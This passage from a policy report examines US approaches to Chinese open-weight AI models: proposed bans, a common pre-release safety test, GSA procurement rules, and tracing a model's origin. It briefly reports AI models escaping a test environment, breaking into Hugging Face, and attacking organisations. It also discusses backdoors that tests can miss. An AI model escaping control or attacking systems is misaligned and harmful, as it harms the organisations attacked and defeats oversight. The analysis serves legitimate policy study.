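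Objecting to all warnings would also make little sense. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in Kimi, it should tell the public without waiting for Congress. Warnings should be judged by whether outsiders can check their claims. CAISI published test scores that other researchers can try to reproduce, but the September advisory on distillation gave outsiders little to check, so critics have a better case against the advisory. They would also have a good case against the Treasury if it pressed companies to disclose their use of Chinese models without ever writing a formal rule.

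### Whether suspicion would spread to American open models

Lambert fears that restricting Chinese open models would lead to restrictions on all open models. In July he expected an executive order, probably limited to government use of Chinese models, but thought that "this is how the dominoes start to fall". Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that a ban would set "an awful precedent". The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cited reports that the White House was considering an order aimed at open models themselves.

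Suspicion could spread in at least two ways. Advocates of open models told Axios they worried that officials might treat distillation as theft and then suspect any cheap open model that performs well, even one trained independently. Officials might also use a restriction designed to punish Chinese copying against a different problem, the danger of releasing any very capable model. Lambert thinks this is likely because policymakers are debating both problems at the same time.

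So far, events have mostly gone against this prediction. Lambert thought the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models that were clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, and he expected such models within six months. Moonshot has since released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Americans can still download them. The White House defended open-weight development in the same week that it accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Decoder reports that after the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The House chairmen who want to restrict Chinese open models also want to subsidise American ones.

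This is decent evidence that officials can distrust Chinese open weights without distrusting American ones, even if lawyers might struggle to write a rule that separates the two. But officials haven't yet had to apply that distinction to a hard case, because the best American open models are well behind the frontier. It will be harder to maintain once an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that can hack into a bank.

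Fear of China might not be the main reason for a restriction on American open weights. Amodei thinks open weights can be riskier than closed models because nobody can withdraw them, and says it does not matter whether they come from China or elsewhere. Someone who agreed with him could want limits on American open weights without having supported a ban on Chinese ones.

### Costs that fall on other people

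Most of these arguments assume that American companies can judge whether a Chinese model is worth using. The main reply is that these companies have little reason to consider harm to others. In the Huawei case that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites, rural phone companies saved money at taxpayers' expense. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) also compares Chinese AI to Huawei's approach to telecoms, saying that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products around them.

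This reply is weakest when the harm is a cyberattack because, as Amodei says, the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Releasing the weights may well harm other people, but an American company that downloads them adds little to that harm.

One company that depends on Qwen gives Beijing almost no leverage, but thousands of them might. Wide use may also help Chinese developers improve. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to further development, which then attracts more users. An American company that runs Qwen privately contributes little to this loop unless it publishes its improvements, which other American developers can also use.

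Customers can also bear a risk they did not choose. If a Chinese model writes insecure code for a payroll company, the bank details of people who have never heard of the model could leak. The company might have to compensate them, which gives it some reason to be careful, but perhaps not enough. An American model could cause the same harm, so this is a reason to test all models used for sensitive work, and to test Chinese ones more closely if they are more likely to contain hidden flaws.

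The cost of replacing Huawei equipment is less relevant. The public paid it because Congress decided to reimburse the phone companies. Congress could announce now that companies building on Chinese models will have to pay for any future replacement themselves, so they would have to consider that cost when choosing a model.

These distinctions favour fairly narrow measures, such as keeping Chinese models out of the systems that control a power grid. In his commentary for the Atlantic Council, Schnapper-Casteras also suggests targeted steps: the government could enforce the laws against fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict prohibited companies' access to advanced chips, and decline to buy particular models. None of these steps would stop a private business from running published weights.

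### American open-weight models

Most critics of a ban, like the House chairmen, would rather have the United States build better open models of its own. The chairmen and the letter's signatories both asked the government for more access to computing power, and the signatories also asked it to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. If American open models caught up, losing Chinese ones would hurt American companies much less, though many companies would probably have switched already.

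Several American companies now publish competitive open-weight models. By November 2026, Meta had released Muse Glimmer, Nvidia had released Nemotron, and the startup Thinking Machines had released Inkling, according to The Jerusalem Post. Amazon has since released Ergo, which Raschka estimates is the most capable American open-weight model, though it is still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

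Open models are hard to make money from because anyone can download them. Brookings notes that startups in this field sell hosting, customised models and AI agents, but investors have put far less money into them than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that earn their money elsewhere have an easier time, since a good free model can bring customers to Amazon's cloud or help Nvidia sell chips. Lambert had urged Microsoft and Meta to release strong open models for similar reasons. He also thought that a capable American release would make the public debate less about China.

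Congress has moved more slowly. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) records that a bill to promote American open models reached the House on August 27. Five days later a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it, according to its Republican sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). It still needs approval from the full committee, both chambers and the president.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, as Evans calls it, would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to the use of American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish a comparison of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models. The adoption figures could finally show how much American companies use Chinese models. Evans's summary does not mention grants or computing time, which the industry and the House chairmen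 both consider important.

The bill would support only open models that Americans develop and make available. It would probably exclude the version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Nvidia compressed and published that version, but Zhipu developed the original.

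## The case for one safety test for Chinese and American models alike

Some opponents of a ban on Chinese models want the government to regulate them under the same rule as American ones. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, made this case soon after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Under its proposal, a model could enter the US market only if it passed tests for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. The government could later remove a model if further tests found a flaw that the first ones had missed.

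Supporters argue that a dangerous model poses the same risk whether it is Chinese or American. The article cites two incidents that summer, both involving American models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. A rule limited to Chinese models would not have prevented either incident. The proposed test might not have done much more to prevent them, because OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and the proposal only controls access to the market.

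Dario Amodei asked for something similar in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He rejected a blanket ban on open weights and called for mandatory pre-release testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The industry's open letter said that defenders need access to capable open models. Amodei thinks wide access could just as easily favour attackers, particularly in biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to develop. He would use test results to decide whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

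Besides testing, Amodei wants measures that depend on a developer's country. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. A test before release would not affect a model that China trained in secret for its army, so he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop distillation.

The Just Security article objects to the distillation part. It accuses Anthropic of using unproven claims to get rid of its open competitors indirectly, and says a company should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That remedy is limited, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power over imports covers physical goods and not files sent over the internet.

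### Which models, and what counts as failing

Neither the article nor Amodei's statement specifies how capable a model must be before the rule applies. Four proposals from June and July 2026 give more detail. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating frontier developers, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggested a new industry-funded regulator. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed a similar idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas (2026) gave the fullest design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

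| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of developers that train models with over 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | Options include fines and a ban on releasing further models |
| Google | Over 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability standard | Independent auditors, who would check procedures before they check models | Not specified |
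| Hassabis | Those that reach set scores on regularly updated benchmarks | A standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | No US deployment, once the test becomes mandatory |
| Thomas | Over 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability test | Examiners from an industry-funded body | No US deployment; the developer can appeal, eventually to a federal court |

The operations in the table are the calculations a computer performs while training a model. A threshold based on them works reasonably well for American developers, who know the figure and would have to report it truthfully, but badly for Chinese models, because outsiders can usually only estimate it. Amodei also says that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so the threshold could miss the distilled models that Washington complains about.

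Another gap in Anthropic's framework is that it would not cover a startup with modest revenue and research spending, however dangerous its model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call a month later to test every sufficiently capable model, although the framework suggests moving to a capability threshold over time. Hassabis's benchmarks avoid both gaps, since testers can run them on any model they can use, whether or not its developer cooperates.

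Hassabis would give testers up to 30 days before release. Testing open-weight models before release is crucial because once the weights are published, a bad result comes too late to keep them from attackers. If Moonshot refused to take part, American testers could start only when the model came out, but they can work quickly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A deadline for publishing results may matter as much as a deadline for testing.

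None of the proposals sets a pass mark. Anthropic's framework comes closest. Under it, a developer would be in violation if an assessment found that its model, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Suppose a closed American model and an open Chinese one are equally good at hacking. The American model might pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and can ban users, while the Chinese model might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

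The best American models are better at cyberattacks than Kimi K3 when their safeguards are switched off. A test that ignored safeguards and excluded K3 for its raw capability would therefore exclude them too.

### Foreign developers and published weights

An American regulator cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing, so Thomas would regulate the American companies that make foreign models available. Cloud hosts, resellers and businesses could not provide access to a closed model until the testing body had certified the version offered in the United States. A government supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it approved. A company could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on the registry, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

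Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Qwen, would therefore have to check that the original was on the registry and vouch for its own changes. This would be much less work than replacing Qwen. If Qwen failed, Airbnb or a cloud company could propose a fix and pay for another test without Alibaba's help.

Making all this mandatory would take an act of Congress. In the meantime, NIST could publish voluntary standards for cloud companies and federal buyers to adopt. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts in this way. The paper estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI enough capacity for regular testing, including of Chinese models.

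If a published model failed a later test, the regulator could remove it from the registry and hosts could take it down, but existing copies would still work. Thomas accepts that a determined individual would get around the rules, but expects the rules to work better on businesses, which account for most use.

Amodei's objection that a ban would not stop attackers also applies to this plan, as it does to any test whose only penalty is exclusion from the American market. A criminal abroad could use Kimi whether or not it was on the registry. The test could still protect American users from models that were unsafe for them, and it might persuade a developer to fix a model before release, but it would do little about weights that were already public.

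Amodei seems to recognise this, since he says that testing must be global to be effective and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-made biological weapons. Under the Just Security proposal, a neutral international agency would ideally do the testing, and China could help build that agency.

Chinese developers have some reason to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says that access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis offers foreign companies. Thomas thinks that access means nothing to developers who give their weights away. But K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has over $20 million in annual revenue to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a ban on hosting K3 in the United States could cost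 Moonshot that business.

Beijing would also find it awkward to reject the principle. Any developer, including an American one, must show the Cyberspace Administration that a model meets Chinese content rules before offering it to the public in China. The export controls under discussion in Beijing would cover closed and open models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Still, a test for dangerous capabilities would require more trust than a censorship check. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the testers' findings could be valuable to national security. Moonshot might reasonably hesitate to show American officials what an unreleased model could do.

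Google and Thomas suggest that each country could eventually test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. This might work between the United States and Britain, but it is hard to imagine Congress at present accepting a Chinese regulator's finding that Kimi was safe. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation. The two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

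### Spillover as the aim

Supporters of a common test want spillover, which is usually discussed as a danger. They would use concern about Chinese models to get a rule that also binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Just Security article responds to a debate about banning Kimi by proposing to test American models too. According to the article, treating only Chinese open weights as too risky would make safety a "smokescreen for protectionism".

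Several supporters of the rule already wanted it before Kimi K3 gave them an occasion to argue for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) records that in June Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation regulation, with power for the government to block or reverse a release. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan in which the evaluator could not block a release. American models also did much to persuade officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about cyberattacks had forced the administration to improvise rules twice that summer, first for Anthropic's models and then for OpenAI's.

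Open-weight models make the case for a common safety test more urgent. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis warned that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He said the large laboratories' future closed models would also pose risks. If Congress passed a common test, it would therefore be difficult to tell how much Chinese competition had contributed to the decision.

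Using the same test for both countries' models also weakens a familiar argument against domestic rules, that the United States should not regulate its developers because China will not regulate its own. If Moonshot's Kimi had to pass the same test as Claude before an American cloud company could host it, Moonshot could not win American customers by skipping the test, though it could still win customers in Brazil or Indonesia that way.

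Some proposals would give the US government much more control over American companies than over Chinese ones. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amodei's November plan, under which agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models and the government could stop a training run inside a laboratory. That could cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which a test for market access might miss. But the US government cannot stop a training run in China, so this part of the plan would bind only developers within its reach, even if the law never mentioned nationality.

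Current policy is closer to the opposite of a common test. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a voluntary White House framework from August under which companies may submit closed models for review before release. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after release. It therefore puts pressure on OpenAI to submit its models but not on Moonshot. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six large American companies signed a further voluntary accord with Trump in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

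### Would an equal test be fair?

Open-weight developers could reasonably complain that the same test would be harder for them to pass. If testers find a new way to make Claude help with an attack, Anthropic can patch it the same day. Moonshot can publish a corrected Kimi, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Because many of the best open models are Chinese, a rule that doesn't mention China could still exclude mostly Chinese models.

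Supporters can reply that the rule would reflect a real difference in risk. An American company that published equally dangerous weights would be treated the same way, and a Chinese company could improve its chances by keeping its model closed. Amodei also mentions research on training methods that might make open weights safer. The reply is a good one as long as testers look only for severe harms. If they also failed models for minor flaws that a closed developer could patch, they would penalise openness for little gain in safety.

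Amodei's approach may be too lenient on some open models. In an August post on X, he said Anthropic favours stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind the frontier, because this helps smaller competitors catch up. But a closed frontier model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than an open model that is six months behind and has none. A rule meant to reduce harm has to account for both a model's capability and how it is released.

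#### Who gains from the rule

The leading closed developers are asking for safety rules just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. Stokel-Walker (2026) raises this concern in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, and the news site Forkast called Amodei's proposal "high-barrier compliance" that favours incumbents. OpenAI can afford a large compliance department, but a startup that fine-tunes open models may struggle to keep up with a registry, especially if the supervisor takes months to add each new release.

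Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help challengers. He points to California's SB 53, an AI safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Thomas adds that participating would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. These replies address the expense of testing fairly well, but they don't settle who would write the tests.

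Under Thomas's plan, American developers would elect some of the testing body's board, while foreign developers would have to follow its rules but could not vote. OpenAI and Anthropic would have some influence over the test that Moonshot must pass. Thomas would give independent members a majority and fund the body through a charge on computing providers, so that no single developer had much financial leverage. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money out of standard-setting altogether. They compare industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies paid by the companies they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

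The stricter separation seems wise here. If the companies that stand to lose most from cheap Chinese models help decide what counts as failing the test, Beijing will call it protectionism, with some justification. A government tester would reduce this problem but could face political pressure, perhaps to fail Kimi during a trade dispute or pass it before a summit. Publishing the methods and most of the results would reduce both risks, because outside researchers could repeat the tests on open-weight models.

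#### What the test would miss

A model can pass tests for hacking, biology and loss of control and still contain a hidden flaw. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary can be measured, and proposes a standard for all models that covers both. It says that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. It proposes using the results to justify restrictions under the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology, so the same test could lead to the kind of ban that the other Just Security article opposes.

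The claim about backdoors is too confident, because a good score cannot rule out a trigger nobody thought to try. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a one-time certificate does not work for systems that keep changing. They favour continuous monitoring, which is easier when the developer cooperates. Political bias is easier to measure, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

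Testing a model would not reveal dependence on its supplier either. Supporters of a common test could accept separate limits based on origin where dependence or a hidden flaw would be especially harmful, such as in power grids and weapons systems.

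## Whether rules on Chinese AI already bind American companies

Depending on its wording, a rule about Chinese models can cover an American company. For example, a start-up in Ohio with only American owners might download Alibaba's Qwen, train it further on financial and legal documents, and run it on rented servers in Virginia. It might then sell the model as a document-reading assistant to a bank, a state agency and a defense contractor. Alibaba would get no money or data from this and may not know that the start-up exists.

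### One product, three customers

The bank is the easiest customer to sell to because no federal ban covers private use of Qwen, and no state appears to have one. Federal regulators expect banks to check their technology suppliers, so the bank will probably ask what the assistant is built on, but it should ask an American developer the same question.

Two proposals could change this. If the Treasury and the White House go ahead with their disclosure plan, the bank might have to tell its customers about Qwen. The House chairmen's proposal would keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, which in US policy includes banking. The bank might then have to stop using the assistant to approve payments but could still use it to summarise contracts. Either measure would need a rule on whether a model still counts as Chinese after an American company has retrained it.

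Whether the start-up could sell to a state agency depends on the state. Texas is the riskiest, because it lists Alibaba as a prohibited developer and its ban covers contractors. An official there would have to decide whether the assistant is still Alibaba's software. Florida bans apps by name and does not list Qwen, so the start-up could probably sell there. In Kansas, anyone trying to block the sale would have to show that China controls the assistant, which would be even harder than for the original Qwen. Before Oregon could block the sale, it would have to add Alibaba to its list of banned vendors or treat it as an affiliate of Ant Group, which is already listed.

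None of these states has specified how much further training would make a Chinese model count as American. The same wording would apply to a start-up that spent $20,000 adjusting Qwen and one that spent $20 million.

The defense contractor may use the assistant even on Pentagon work, because the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a ban only for DeepSeek. But the contractor needs to know that DeepSeek did not develop the underlying model. The name Qwen isn't enough to confirm this, because in January 2025 DeepSeek published several models that it had made by training Qwen on R1's outputs. The contractor would have good reason to keep the assistant off Pentagon contracts if the start-up began with one of those models, but not if it began with Alibaba's own release.

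If the Secretary of Defense later issued guidance against Alibaba's models, the start-up could argue, perhaps successfully, that it had developed the assistant itself. But a cautious contractor would probably drop the product before the question was settled.

The Pentagon also wants to extend its foreign-ownership disclosure rules to 38,000 contractors. Contract lawyers and trade groups object that this could delay purchases and that the exemption for commercial contractors is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The disclosures would not reveal the use of Qwen by the start-up in this example, because its owners are American. A company with an investor in Shenzhen might have to report that investor even if it had trained its own model entirely in Ohio.

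### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere run

Anysphere is the company in the House inquiry most like the start-up, because it sells a product built on a Chinese model, while Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models to run their own services.

| Company | Chinese models | Where they run | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | A service provider's servers in the United States | About 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, plus summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls |
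| DoorDash | 25 model families | Computing that DoorDash pays for, with no payments to the developers | At least $5,000 in running costs for each family |
| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5, trained further on code and sold as Composer 2 | Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, according to Moonshot | The flagship model in Cursor |

Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the committees' report and found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law. The committees learned most of these details by requesting documents and briefings, because free models leave little trace in spending records. IANS reports that DoorDash's engineers had also downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Tests that never become products are even harder for outsiders to notice.

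Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and said it performed about as well as top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. It disclosed the connection to Kimi, a Chinese model, only later, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A business that bought Cursor in the first days after the release could therefore have told its customers in good faith that it used no Chinese AI.

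Anysphere has since told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). If Anysphere replaces Kimi, that would be the clearest case so far of an American developer changing its own model because of US policy on China.

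But it would be poor evidence that a rule had forced the change, because no current rule requires it. Anysphere may be reacting to the inquiry or the chance of a future ban. Its new owner, SpaceX, also has commercial reasons to prefer Cursor without Kimi, because it is a large Pentagon contractor and makes the Grok models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion.

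### Tracing a model's origin

Every rule that depends on a model's origin requires somebody to find out where the model came from. This is fairly easy for someone who has the weights. Further training usually changes them only a little, so a derivative of Qwen will resemble Qwen much more closely than an independently trained model would. Tracing the origin is much harder for a customer who can only send the model questions over the internet, and who would have to rely on clues, such as a label left in the software, or take the provider's word for it.

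Distillation is even harder to trace. If an American developer trains a new model on Qwen's answers, the new model has its own weights, and comparing them with Qwen's will not reveal the connection. Washington's own complaint about distillation implies that such a model is partly Chinese, but the bans described above depend on who developed or controls a model, so they would probably not cover it.

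The House chairmen propose an AI bill of materials as a remedy, similar to the lists of code libraries that software companies already produce. The start-up's list might include the exact version of Qwen, where it was downloaded, the data used in further training, and any smaller models in the product, such as one that turns scanned pages into text.

The list would be only as accurate as each supplier's records. If the start-up bought its scanning tool from another company, it would need that company's list too. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is an exact copy of a published model, but further training changes the fingerprint completely. The defense contractor would be relying on statements from suppliers up the chain, most of which it could not check.

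#### Why companies with no Chinese models must comply too

Suppose a competitor in Michigan sells a similar assistant but trained its own model from scratch. The defense contractor can't tell the two products apart by using them, so it has to ask both companies the same questions. The Michigan company must show that it uses no Chinese models, which may take more work than admitting to one, because it has to check the scanning tool, the filter that blocks abusive requests and perhaps the coding assistant its programmers use.

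A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A lawyer would therefore want records to support a statement such as "this product contains no AI from DeepSeek", even though the defense act does not require contractors to certify it.

A public disclosure rule might require less of the Michigan company. If only companies that use Chinese models have to post a notice, it can post nothing. But customers would take the missing notice to mean that the company had checked, so it would still need to know whether it uses a Chinese model.

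### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, has gone furthest in putting such duties into a standard contract. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause for its Schedules program, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies buy from. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA released the draft outside the normal rulemaking process and left very little time for comments.

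The March draft combined a preference for American AI with terms that would have bound American developers. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* connects the preference to a memo from the White House budget office. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Contractors would have had to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). They would also have had to let the government use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which could have overridden a developer's limits on how customers may use its models.

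The definition could have caused problems for models other than Qwen. Alibaba did part of the work on the Ohio start-up's assistant in China, and the definition sets no minimum American share. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London, so on a strict reading even Gemini might not have qualified.

#### The June draft and the comments on it

GSA published a revised draft in June that dropped the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also moved towards risk-based screening for foreign ownership. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed this.

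The new draft created a different problem because its duties would "flow down", meaning the main contractor would have to pass them on to everyone in the model's supply chain. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight warned that the supply chain could include developers that were not party to the government contract.

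GSA (2026) took comments until August 3 and received more than 75. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main objections. Nvidia said that a company that publishes open weights may never see government data and could not meet the rule's duties, so the rule would shut its models out of government work. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency lacked the authority to impose a government-wide rule. A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee that other companies' models were politically neutral.

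These objections to the June draft are fair, and they apply to American models as much as to Chinese ones. An agency that wanted to run an American open-weight model might have found no contractor who could get the required promises from the model's publisher.

#### The clause now in force

In late September GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to the agency's purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. A formal rule is supposed to follow after another round of comments, but GSA had not announced any dates (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

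This version is narrower. It applies when the government buys AI, but usually not when a contractor uses it internally. The duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. A company that sold accounting services to the government could therefore let its programmers use Composer 2, unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

Suppose the Ohio start-up now sells its assistant to a federal agency through GSA. It would have to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, collect attestations from them and report any material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The company that runs the servers in Virginia would have to sign an attestation, but Alibaba would not, because it supplies nothing under the contract and handles no government data.

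The clause still contains requirements on a model's origin and foreign control. A contractor need not pass these on for a fully open model, whose developer has published its code, training data and weights. This exception does not cover a model with only its weights published. It depends on how much a developer publishes, not where the developer is based, so it would apply to a Chinese university that published everything but not to an American company that kept its training data private.

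Other terms apply to every language model the government buys under the clause. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. The government may test the model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides a developer's terms of service where the two conflict.

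Reactions in October were more favorable than in August. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when GSA cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement she considers unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version left less room for political misuse, though an official could still pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could call content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also quotes an industry group that still saw obstacles for technology companies.

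### Compliance costs or regulation of frontier developers?

The duty to trace a model's origin is mainly a compliance cost. OpenAI and Anthropic know who trained their models and can say so without changing how they train, test or release them. Companies that build products from other developers' models, such as the Ohio start-up, have to do most of the work. The rules may help the largest developers of closed models, because a contractor worried about compliance can avoid most questions about origin by buying Claude or GPT.

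GSA's clause comes closer to regulation. If OpenAI sold a model to an agency under the clause and then weakened the model's safeguards, OpenAI would have to report the change within a week. The agency could run its own tests and stop using the model. A developer might find it easier to change the model for all its customers than to maintain a separate government version. But a developer can avoid the clause by not selling to the government through GSA, and the clause does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model to the public.

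These terms are also weak evidence of spillover, because most of them did not come from rules on Chinese AI, and OpenAI's duties would hardly change if GSA deleted every reference to foreign control. The language on bias comes from a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI in government, and the data rules would make sense even if every model were American.

The March draft is a better example, because its definition of American AI could have excluded models from American companies. GSA had moved away from that approach by June, after contractors objected. For now, rules on Chinese AI require some American companies to check and certify their products, but there is no clear case of the rules forcing a frontier developer to change or withdraw a model.

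## How supply-chain law made for foreign threats was used against Anthropic

On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government usually gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth relied on two laws that Congress passed mainly out of concern about foreign suppliers, years before DeepSeek existed. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he acted legally.

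### The two laws

The older law, section 3252 of title 10, comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. A Senate committee worried that the global IT industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

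Congress enacted section 4713 of title 41 in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, after banning Kaspersky's software from federal systems in 2017 and restricting Huawei and ZTE equipment in the summer of 2018. The No Adversarial AI Act would direct agencies to use the same section against Chinese models.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency |
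| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Information technology more generally |
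| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
| Main safeguard | The Pentagon must tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered | The supplier normally gets 30 days to respond before the decision |

Both laws let the government exclude a company as a subcontractor as well as a direct supplier. This is their main advantage over cancelling a contract, after which Claude could still reach the government through another company's product. Neither law lets the Pentagon tell its contractors whom they may deal with in unrelated business.

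### A dispute over two uses of Claude

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

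In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

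Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was therefore largely about who would set the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never have a veto over the military.

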